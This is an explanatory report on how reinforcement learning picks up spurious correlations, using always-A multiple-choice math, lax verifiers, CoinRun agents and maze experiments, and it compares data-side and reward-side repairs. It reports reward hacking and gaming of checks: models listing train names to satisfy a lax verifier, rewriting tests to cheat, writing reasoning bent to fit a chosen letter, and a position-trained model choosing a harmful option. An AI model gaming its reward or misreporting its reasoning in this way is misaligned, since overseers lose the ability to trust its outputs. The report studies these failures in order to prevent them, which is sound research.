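# Fixing spurious correlations in reinforcement learning: changing the data or changing the reward

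## Confounded training data and the two places to intervene

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Training can go wrong even when every score is accurate. If something incidental in the training data regularly accompanies the right answer, a model can earn its reward by relying on that instead of solving the task. For example, if the correct option in a set of multiple-choice math questions is always A, a model that ignores the problems and picks A earns the same full reward as one that solves them all.

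Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built this case deliberately. They converted word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math, into four-option questions, using a language model to write three wrong options for each based on common procedural mistakes. In one version of the training set, they shuffled the correct option among A, B, C and D. In the other, they always put it at A and changed nothing else. All 1,266 questions in the always-A version are labeled correctly, so checking them one by one would reveal no error. Many of the models trained on it still kept choosing A when the test questions had shuffled options.

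### Policies, rewards and shortcuts

A *policy* is the rule a model uses to choose outputs or actions, and training adjusts it. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Sampling tokens until the response ends produces a *rollout*. For a math question, a rollout is the written reasoning and the chosen letter, and for an agent in a video game, it is one run through a level. The *reward* is the rollout's score. Language models usually receive one reward for the whole response, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, whereas agents in classical reinforcement learning often receive rewards step by step.

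When questions have an answer key, a program called a verifier can compute the reward. This is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For multiple-choice questions, the verifier can be quite crude. The one in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) searches the response for the selected letter and compares it with the key. Mishra and colleagues likewise rewarded the right letter and the required format, but not the quality of the reasoning or its agreement with the letter.

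A *spurious feature* predicts reward in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes a prompt as $x = (x_c, a)$, where $x_c$ represents the task-relevant features and $a$ is an attribute that only correlates with the correct behavior. In one experiment, $a$ was a REFERENCE tag in front of factual questions, and the correct behavior was a web search. In the math questions, $a$ is the position of the correct value. Training data are *confounded* when the spurious feature and the correct behavior occur together so often that following the feature earns about as much reward as doing the task. A policy that follows the feature instead of doing the task is a *shortcut*. Confounding comes in degrees. If the correct option is A in 90 percent of questions, a policy of always choosing A earns 90 percent of the available reward, and if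 it is A in every question, the same policy earns all of it.

Research on spurious rewards has a similar name but addresses a different problem. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random or wrong rewards still raise math scores in some models. This finding concerns habits from pretraining that the algorithm amplifies, not features that accompany right answers.

In supervised learning, the developer supplies both the inputs and the outputs to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates part of the training data itself, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The developer supplies prompts or game levels, and the policy supplies the responses. Changing the data therefore changes the situations the policy meets, and affects its responses only indirectly.

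### From scores to updates

Much of the work on language models uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and gives each rollout an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

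A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the rollout, including the reasoning tokens, receives the same advantage.

Suppose we sample eight rollouts for one question from the always-A set. Three calculate the correct value and select A, the option that lists it. Three make arithmetic errors but still select A, and two select C. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each rollout that chose A gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each that chose C gets about −1.73. Rollouts with correct and incorrect arithmetic are reinforced equally when they choose A, because the rewards in this group depend only on whether the rollout chose A.

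If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. For rewards of 0 or 1, *VeriGate* (2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a rollout earns the reward and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts and $p = 0.95$, this happens in about 66 percent of groups. A policy that always picks A has $p = 1$ on questions whose correct answer is always A, so further training on them produces no reward signal to move the model off the shortcut.

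### Rewards fitted to comparisons

Helpfulness and tone have no answer key. For such qualities developers train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another model mark the better one, and fit the scores to those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) states as

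$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a response that scores 2 points higher has about an 88 percent chance. Fitting $r$ means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Training then adjusts the policy to increase $r$, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

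Comparisons can be confounded in the same way as the math questions. Suppose annotators prefer the more careful of two answers, and the careful answer is nearly always the longer one. A score based on length then fits the comparisons almost as well as one based on care. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that reward models learn this way. This moves the problem one stage earlier, to the reward model. Each comparison may be right, but the reward model still scores padded answers too high, and the policy trains on those incorrect scores.

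### A wrong reward, and a right reward on confounded data

*Reward hacking* occurs when the reward scores some outputs wrongly and the policy learns to produce them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and, as a result, performing poorly on the true reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test for single rollouts, counting a rollout as reward hacking if its stand-in reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

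*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and the verifier accepted these lists because it checks only whether the output assigns the right direction to each train in the problem. Helff and colleagues then wrote a stricter verifier that renames the trains before checking, so that a rule about red cars still passes and a list of old names fails. They trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. The gap between the reward under the lax check and the reward under the strict check kept widening for the copy trained with the lax verifier and stayed near zero for the other.

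On the always-A questions, the verifier grades the chosen letter correctly because A is the right answer each time, but high reward doesn't show that the model learned the intended policy. Competent pursuit of an unintended goal after training on a reward that was correct in training is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in game-playing agents. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, and it still ran to the end after the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism in general terms. Two settings of a model's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on new data. Which one training reaches depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive bias, meaning the kinds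 of solution that the model and the algorithm make more likely.

Shah and colleagues use the term only for models that could still do the intended task, which excludes a model that has forgotten arithmetic and guesses A. At least some of the always-A models qualify. When asked how much more one juice box costs than another, one of them correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, but selected A.

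If the reward is wrong, a careful grader can find at least one output whose score should change. When the reward is right but the training data is confounded, the grader will find no such output, so the developer has to examine the data as a whole or test the model on cases where the feature doesn't accompany the correct answer.

The line between the two failures is less firm than their definitions suggest, because it depends on what the developer meant to reward. If the developer wanted sound reasoning and not just the right letter, then a rollout that gets the arithmetic wrong but still answers A received the wrong score. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Mishra and colleagues describe their case as goal misgeneralization but put "reward hacking" in the title, and Deng and Yang (2024) write of "data-induced reward hacking" when a model pursues response length because length was correlated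 with human preference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can also occur in one training run.

A model does not always learn an available exploit. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models an arithmetic task in which they could rewrite the test instead of solving the problem, and only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Results on the always-A questions also vary between models. A fix may therefore appear to work when the model would have learned little of the exploit anyway, so experiments need a comparison run without the fix.

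### The repairs

Developers can change the data the policy trains on or the reward its outputs receive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of cases in which AI systems found unintended solutions, generally recommends a new reward when the reward is flawed and a better environment when the environment has loopholes, though it notes that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. By that logic, confounded data would call for new data. In practice developers try both, since a reward that is correct on every example can still be made more informative.

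| Side | Repair | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Subsampling | Drops examples until the feature no longer predicts the answer | Discard questions with the answer at A until A is correct a quarter of the time |
| Data | Reweighting | Keeps all examples but counts the rare kind more heavily | Give more weight to questions with the answer at B, C or D |
| Data | Counterfactual examples | Adds copies in which only the spurious feature differs | The same question with its options in another order |
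| Data | New environments | Adds situations in which the feature and the task come apart | Game levels with the coin away from the end |
| Reward | Penalty | Subtracts reward for an unwanted property | A deduction for length |
| Reward | Added objective | Adds a second score to the original one | A consistency reward when the chosen letter matches the number in the reasoning |
| Reward | Judge of single decisions | Has a model rate individual steps | A deduction for each web search that the question did not require |
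| Reward | Debiased reward model | Refits the reward model so that its score stops tracking the feature | Equal scores for short and long answers of equal quality |

The reward-side rows overlap. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, for example, a language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and a penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. A correct answer receives 0.5 instead of 1 if the model made one needless search, and 0 if it made two. The judge provides the information, and the penalty turns it into reward. The judge sees the question, the type of tool and the input to the tool, and is instructed to assess whether the task needs the tool at all, not whether the input looks sensible.

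Each repair relies on an assumption. Subsampling and reweighting need at least a few examples where the feature and the answer disagree, and the always-A set has none. New environments help only if the reward is accurate in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a way to find such environments, states this assumption and warns that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. A penalty requires the developer to know which property to penalize, and a judge can make its own errors.

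Some repairs combine features of changing the data and changing the reward. The stricter verifier of Helff and colleagues checks each rule against a copy of the problem in which only the names of the trains differ. That copy is a counterfactual example, but the policy never trains on it as a prompt, so it affects training only through the score.

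## When a change to the data or the reward can tell a shortcut from the task

An added reward can stop a model from using a shortcut only if it scores the shortcut and the intended policy differently on outputs the model produces in training. Several natural fixes don't meet this condition. Changing the data can meet it without a new reward, provided the new data include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

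### The condition for an added reward

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on the training prompts under the original reward $R$, and let $J_F(\pi)$ be its average under an added reward $F$, which the developer includes with weight $\lambda$. The intended policy $\pi^*$ earns more in total than the shortcut $\pi_s$ only if

$$\lambda\,\big[J_F(\pi^*) - J_F(\pi_s)\big] > J_R(\pi_s) - J_R(\pi^*)$$

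The right side of the inequality is the shortcut's lead over the intended policy under the original reward. On heavily confounded data that lead is usually zero or positive, so the added reward has to favor the intended policy on average. If $F$ gives both policies the same average, the left side is zero however large the weight $\lambda$ is. New data changes the prompts that enter the averages, which can make the right side negative.

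Both averages also depend on the policy's current outputs, so an added reward that separates the two policies on a fixed set of sample outputs may stop doing so once training changes the outputs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states a similar condition for agents in simulated environments. In its running example, a mouse's true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lies. A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. Training in such mazes does not discourage the mouse from heading for the corner.

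A few mazes with the cheese outside the corner may not be enough to rule out the shortcut. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the paper considers every policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than $\varepsilon$, at least one policy within the margin pursues the proxy goal in every maze. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 2 percent of mazes and the margin is 0.03, a mouse that always goes to the corner and ignores the cheese still counts as trained. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how often training produces it, because it doesn't account for inductive bias.

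The paper proposes minimizing the worst-case *regret*, where regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible in the same maze. An adversary picks the mazes where the regret is largest, which for a corner-seeking mouse are those with the cheese outside the corner. The guarantee covers only mazes that the adversary can reach. The paper concedes that a solution may need other assumptions if every accessible maze is non-distinguishing.

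### Potential-based shaping

Developers often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an example from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back together give $(-1+3)+(-1)=+1$, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal.

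Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The developer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays the change in potential for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step back now loses 3, so a step towards the goal and a step back together reduce the reward by 2, as they did before shaping.

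The same cancellation happens along any path. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the two ends of the sum appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. For an endless task with $\gamma<1$ and bounded potentials, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero. For a task that ends, the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Each policy's value therefore falls by the same amount, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is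 a poor guide to the task.

We can check the result action by action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $E$ averages over possible next states:

$$Q^*(s,a)=E\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

If we subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of this equation, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets, we get the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, whose solution is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The best action in each state doesn't change, because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action.

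For a language model, the state is the text so far. Suppose a developer gives a potential of 0.2 to any text that contains a correct first step of the calculation. A rollout gains 0.2 when the model writes that step and loses 0.2 when the rollout ends, because the final potential is zero. A model that solves the problem and a model that picks A both finish with their original rewards. In GRPO with one score per rollout, the shaping rewards sum to minus the potential of the prompt. All rollouts in a group share that prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes this sum.

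This invariance is useful when shaping is meant to speed up learning, because it stops the added reward from creating new exploits, but it rules the method out for removing a shortcut. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can lead to suboptimal policies in some tasks unless the developer assumes more about the task. An added reward meant to make a shortcut suboptimal therefore can't have the general guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. Neither result applies when a developer replaces the reward with a refitted reward model because, as Bahrpeyma stresses, the guarantee covers a term added to the original reward.

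Potential-based shaping can still affect how training proceeds. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of each action's value. If the shortcut and the task earn exactly the same reward, different starting estimates could conceivably lead the learner to favour one of them. But the proof concerns learners that store their estimates in a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks without qualification.

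### Rewards for agreement and for correct reasoning

Exact ties are also less common than they look. The payoffs below are this report's own calculation from assumed numbers, not experimental results. Suppose a model answers four-option math questions, and its reasoning reaches the correct value with probability $p=0.7$ and otherwise reaches one of the wrong options. The correct answer is A in a share $q$ of the questions, independently of difficulty. A correct choice earns 1, and the developer adds a consistency reward of $\lambda$ when the model chooses the letter of the value its reasoning reached.

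A model that solves the questions always picks the option its reasoning supports, so it earns $0.7+\lambda$. If a model reasons honestly but picks A regardless, then at $q=1$ its choice is always correct and agrees with its reasoning whenever the reasoning is right, so it earns $1+0.7\lambda$. A model that picks A and writes reasoning that ends at whatever value A lists earns $q+\lambda$.

| Policy | Reward at $q=1$ | No consistency reward | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=2$ |
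|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the question | $0.7+\lambda$ | 0.70 | 1.20 | 2.70 |
| Pick A, honest reasoning | $1+0.7\lambda$ | 1.00 | 1.35 | 2.40 |
| Pick A, reasoning bent to fit | $1+\lambda$ | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Without the added reward, solving earns less than picking A, because the solving model loses reward on the 30 percent of questions where it makes a mistake, while a model that picks A never loses any. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, solving earns more than picking A with honest reasoning. But picking A with bent reasoning earns more than solving whenever $q$ exceeds $p$, for any $\lambda$, because both policies collect the full $\lambda$. With 90 percent of answers at A, bent reasoning earns $0.9+\lambda$ and solving earns $0.7+\lambda$. Experiments would have to show whether a language model finds this policy in training, but the reward does not favor solving.

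Suppose the developer instead adds a reward of $\mu$ when the reasoning reaches the correct value. The solving model earns $0.7+0.7\mu$, and the model that reasons honestly and picks A earns $q+0.7\mu$. The new term cancels again because it rewards correct arithmetic, which both models do equally often, and does not penalize ignoring the arithmetic when choosing a letter. A check that reads only the final number is even worse at $q=1$. The value listed at A is then always correct, so reasoning bent to end at that value always passes the check and earns $1+\mu$.

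A model can gain reward from the shortcut without using it on every question. Suppose it can tell when its reasoning has failed. It solves the 70 percent of questions it can, and on the rest it either guesses at random, which succeeds a quarter of the time, or picks A, which succeeds with probability $q$. Picking A instead of guessing at random changes its average reward by $0.3\,(q-0.25)$, which is a gain whenever $q$ exceeds 1/4. If the developer cuts the share of correct answers at A from 100 to 40 percent, always picking A earns much less than solving, but A is still the best guess on questions the model can't solve.

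This leftover habit would be hard to spot from accuracy. On shuffled test questions, A is as likely to be correct as any other letter, so the model that falls back on A and the model that guesses at random both score 77.5 percent. But the first model answers A 47.5 percent of the time, while the second does so 25 percent of the time.

### Asking for the same answer in a different order

Another added reward does distinguish the policies. The developer shows each question twice, moving a different value into position A the second time, and adds a reward of $\rho$ if the model picks the same value in both versions. The developer still rewards correctness only in the original order. A model that always picks A chooses a different value each time, so it never receives $\rho$. Distorting its reasoning doesn't help, because the chosen value changes whatever the reasoning contains.

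At $q=1$ the shortcut earns 1. A solving model that reaches the same value in both versions earns $0.7+\rho$, so it beats the shortcut when $\rho$ exceeds 0.3. If the solver's two attempts are independent and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it gives the same answer twice only 52 percent of the time, and $\rho$ has to exceed about 0.58. But $\rho$ can also be too large. A model that always picks the smallest number gives the same answer in any order, and if the smallest number is right a quarter of the time, it earns $0.25+\rho$. It would then earn more than the solver with independent attempts if $\rho$ exceeded about 0.94.

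Mishra and colleagues used the same kind of swap to measure a model's behavior rather than to reward it. They gave models a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The model most affected by always-A training chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when that option was listed as A, and in none when it was listed as B. The original model and a copy trained on shuffled questions chose it in at most 4 percent of samples in either position. The test used a single prompt with 50 samples per condition, but it clearly shows how a swap can reveal a position rule.

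Although the repeated-answer bonus is formally a change to the reward, it is in substance a change to the data, because the second version of each question has its correct answer away from A, and the always-A set contains no such prompt. A developer with an answer key could drop the bonus and grade the reordered copies for correctness. If each question appears four times, with its correct answer in a different position each time, always picking A earns 0.25 and solving the questions earns 0.7. Picking A when unsure is then no better than guessing. With only one extra copy per question, half the correct answers would still be at A, so picking A when unsure would keep some advantage. The bonus is mainly useful when no key exists, since a program can check whether two answers match without knowing which answer is right.

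### What a judge has to know

A judge can also add information that the original reward lacks. Yang and colleagues instruct their judge to label a tool necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. The task reward cannot supply this information, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

The judge still has to score the two policies differently on the training prompts. In the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, all 500 factual questions carry the misleading tag and none of the 500 math problems do, so an agent that searches exactly when it sees the tag searches only on factual questions. If the judge approved all of those searches, the agent would receive no penalty and would earn the same reward as one that searches when it needs to. The judge can separate them only on tagged questions that a competent model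 could answer from memory. Stray searches on math problems also draw the penalty during training, but an agent that strictly follows the tag makes none. Training never includes a tagged math problem, so good behavior on such problems has to come partly from generalization.

The multiple-choice example shows how accurate a judge would have to be. Let the judge flag bent reasoning with probability $d$ and honest reasoning with probability $f$, and let each flag subtract $\kappa$ from the reward. At $q=1$, a model could solve what it can and bend its reasoning towards A on the other 30 percent. That raises its correctness reward by 0.3 and its expected penalty by $0.3\,\kappa\,(d-f)$, so solving earns more reward only if $\kappa(d-f)$ exceeds 1. No penalty is large enough if the judge flags honest and bent reasoning equally often. With $d=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, the penalty has to be larger than about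 1.43, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The developer also needs a consistency reward above 1 to deter answers that openly contradict their reasoning.

### Reweighting and missing combinations

Data-level fixes have their own requirement, which is clearest in methods that keep the existing examples and change how heavily they count. These methods divide the data into groups. For the math questions, a group might be all questions with the correct answer at the same letter. *Importance weighting* then gives rare groups more influence. In the version that *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes, every group contributes equally:

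$$\hat L_{\mathrm{IW}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\;\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $n$ is the number of examples and $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of the data in example $i$'s group. *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimization, looks only at the group with the highest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

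$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;E_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the data in group $g$. Both formulas carry over to rewards if we replace the loss with the negative reward.

Suppose 90 percent of correct answers are at A and the rest are spread evenly over B, C and D. Weighting the four positions equally makes each question with its answer at B, C or D count 27 times as much as a question with its answer at A. Always picking A then earns a weighted average of 0.25 instead of 0.9, while solving the questions earns 0.7. Under Group DRO, which uses the reward of the worst group, always picking A earns 0 because it gets every question in the other three groups wrong, and solving still earns 0.7.

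At 100 percent, as in the always-A set, all the data fall into one group, so neither method has anything to upweight and both objectives reduce to ordinary training.

Very small groups also cause problems. Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on classifiers for three datasets. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and only 56 of 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, hair color is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, pairs of sentences that contradict each other often contain words such as "never". The table gives each classifier's test accuracy, in percent, on its worst group.

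| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, default settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

With default settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, including the rare ones. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. Group DRO helped much more when the researchers kept the networks from memorizing the rare examples, either by stopping training early or, for the two image datasets, by penalizing large parameter values. A policy could similarly pick A on every question except a few it had memorized.

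Of the two methods, Group DRO usually does better. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), its accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was 91.4 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for reweighting. It also did better on CelebA and MultiNLI, but worse on CivilComments, a set of online comments, where it scored 70.0 percent to reweighting's 72.0. Neither method can make 56 photos representative of all waterbirds on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) argues that training has to allow explicitly for small groups that misrepresent the cases they stand for.

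When the data lacks a combination altogether, the developer has to create it. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* for robots that learn from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards. They edited the first frame of a video to change the background or lighting, then had a generative model produce the rest, using outlines from the original video to preserve the motion. The robot then saw the same action in front of different backgrounds. Too much synthetic video could dilute the real demonstrations and make training unstable. With a chosen mix of real and synthetic video, the policies' success rate in unfamiliar conditions rose by more than 54 percent. Reordering answer options is far safer than generating video, because a program can do it without changing the problem.

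New data also has to break the particular link that the shortcut relies on. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a self-driving car that has met heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Human activity drives this pattern, but the car does not observe that activity and the reward does not depend on it, so the reward needs no repair. Their method trains a policy for the worst case over different distributions of the hidden cause. In some tasks of $T$ steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, this policy earns at least $T/8$ more under shifts in the hidden cause than a policy trained against general disturbances in how the environment behaves, however strong those disturbances were.

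### When every rollout earns the same score

Even well-balanced data may fail to repair a model that already follows the shortcut. After always-A training, one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested chose A on about 99 percent of shuffled questions. Suppose such a model gets a question whose answer is C and, in the most favorable case, chooses C the other 1 percent of the time. In GRPO with eight rollouts per question, $0.99^8$, or about 92 percent, of groups would contain no correct answer. The reward signal from those groups is zero, and reweighting it by a factor of 27 leaves it at zero.

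If one rollout chooses C, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. Repair may therefore start slowly and speed up as correct choices become more common. Questions with the answer at A have the opposite effect and reinforce choosing A, since a lone rollout that chooses another option gets −2.65. In a balanced set, there are three questions with the answer elsewhere for every question with the answer at A.

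Adding a reward can break a tie between rollouts without removing the shortcut. Suppose all eight rollouts choose A on a question where A is correct, and the reasoning agrees with the choice in six of them. A consistency reward of any size gives those six an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight $\lambda$. The model learns to make its reasoning match A, but the update contains no example of choosing another letter.

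The update requires variety among the rollouts. With 64 rollouts per question instead of eight, about 47 percent of groups would include a correct choice of C, but this would take eight times as much sampling. If the model always chooses A, no group size is large enough, and the developer has to supply correct responses for it to imitate or go back to a version from before the always-A training.

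## Agents in simulated environments

Researchers first isolated this problem in simple video games, where they can move the rewarded object after training and see whether the agent follows it. They can also generate training levels with any degree of confounding.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always stood at the right end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

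An agent that ignores the coin still hits it quite often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the training, reports that its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues also reran the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. We therefore need to know how often the shortcut succeeds by luck before we can judge a repair.

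Langosco and colleagues also checked what their agent had learned instead. It could have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right, which look the same in training. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got that far, so it was moving right. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's updates, had learned a different feature. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. A developer who looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent stops at the wall.

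When coins were placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares helped further. The reward function stayed the same throughout. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20 percent of each level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location unless the region was quite large.

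The confounding can also come from episode length. In Monster Gridworld, an environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes does well by collecting shields even if it ignores the monsters. In 200-step tests, this agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because they included periods without monsters.

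The developer could fix Monster Gridworld easily once the cause was known. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment, since training always holds many features of the world fixed.

### Searching for levels that expose the shortcut

A training method can itself search for levels in which pursuing the proxy goal differs from pursuing the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested this in three grid mazes and measured how rare these distinguishing levels could be. They made up 0.001 to 10 percent of the underlying mix of levels, with 0 and 100 percent as baselines.

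Domain randomization, the ordinary method, samples levels from the fixed mix. The two alternatives keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. Robust prioritized level replay can only reuse levels it has already sampled, while ACCEL also makes random edits to the levels it trains on and keeps edited versions with high regret.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary sampling | Results with regret-based training |
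|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | About 10 percent | All versions worked at 1 percent, and some below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish where the cheese usually lies | About 1 percent | Worked at shares too small for ordinary sampling |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | About 10 percent | Some versions worked at smaller shares, but one did worse than ordinary sampling |

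These methods usually succeeded by training on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the training mix, which in effect rebalanced the data. Unlike Group DRO, which needs examples sorted into groups, they do not require the developer to know the spurious feature in advance.

Regret-based methods need a good estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in each level. The practical estimator approximated this with the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely earns a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best possible return is too low and the level appears to have little regret even though the agent is playing it badly. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than ordinary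 sampling. When the researchers instead computed the best possible return with a graph algorithm, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

If the mix contains no distinguishing levels, replay cannot find any. In a further experiment, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without such levels in the mix, provided that its edits could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The edits in the main experiments could not do this.

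### Correlations that acting does not break

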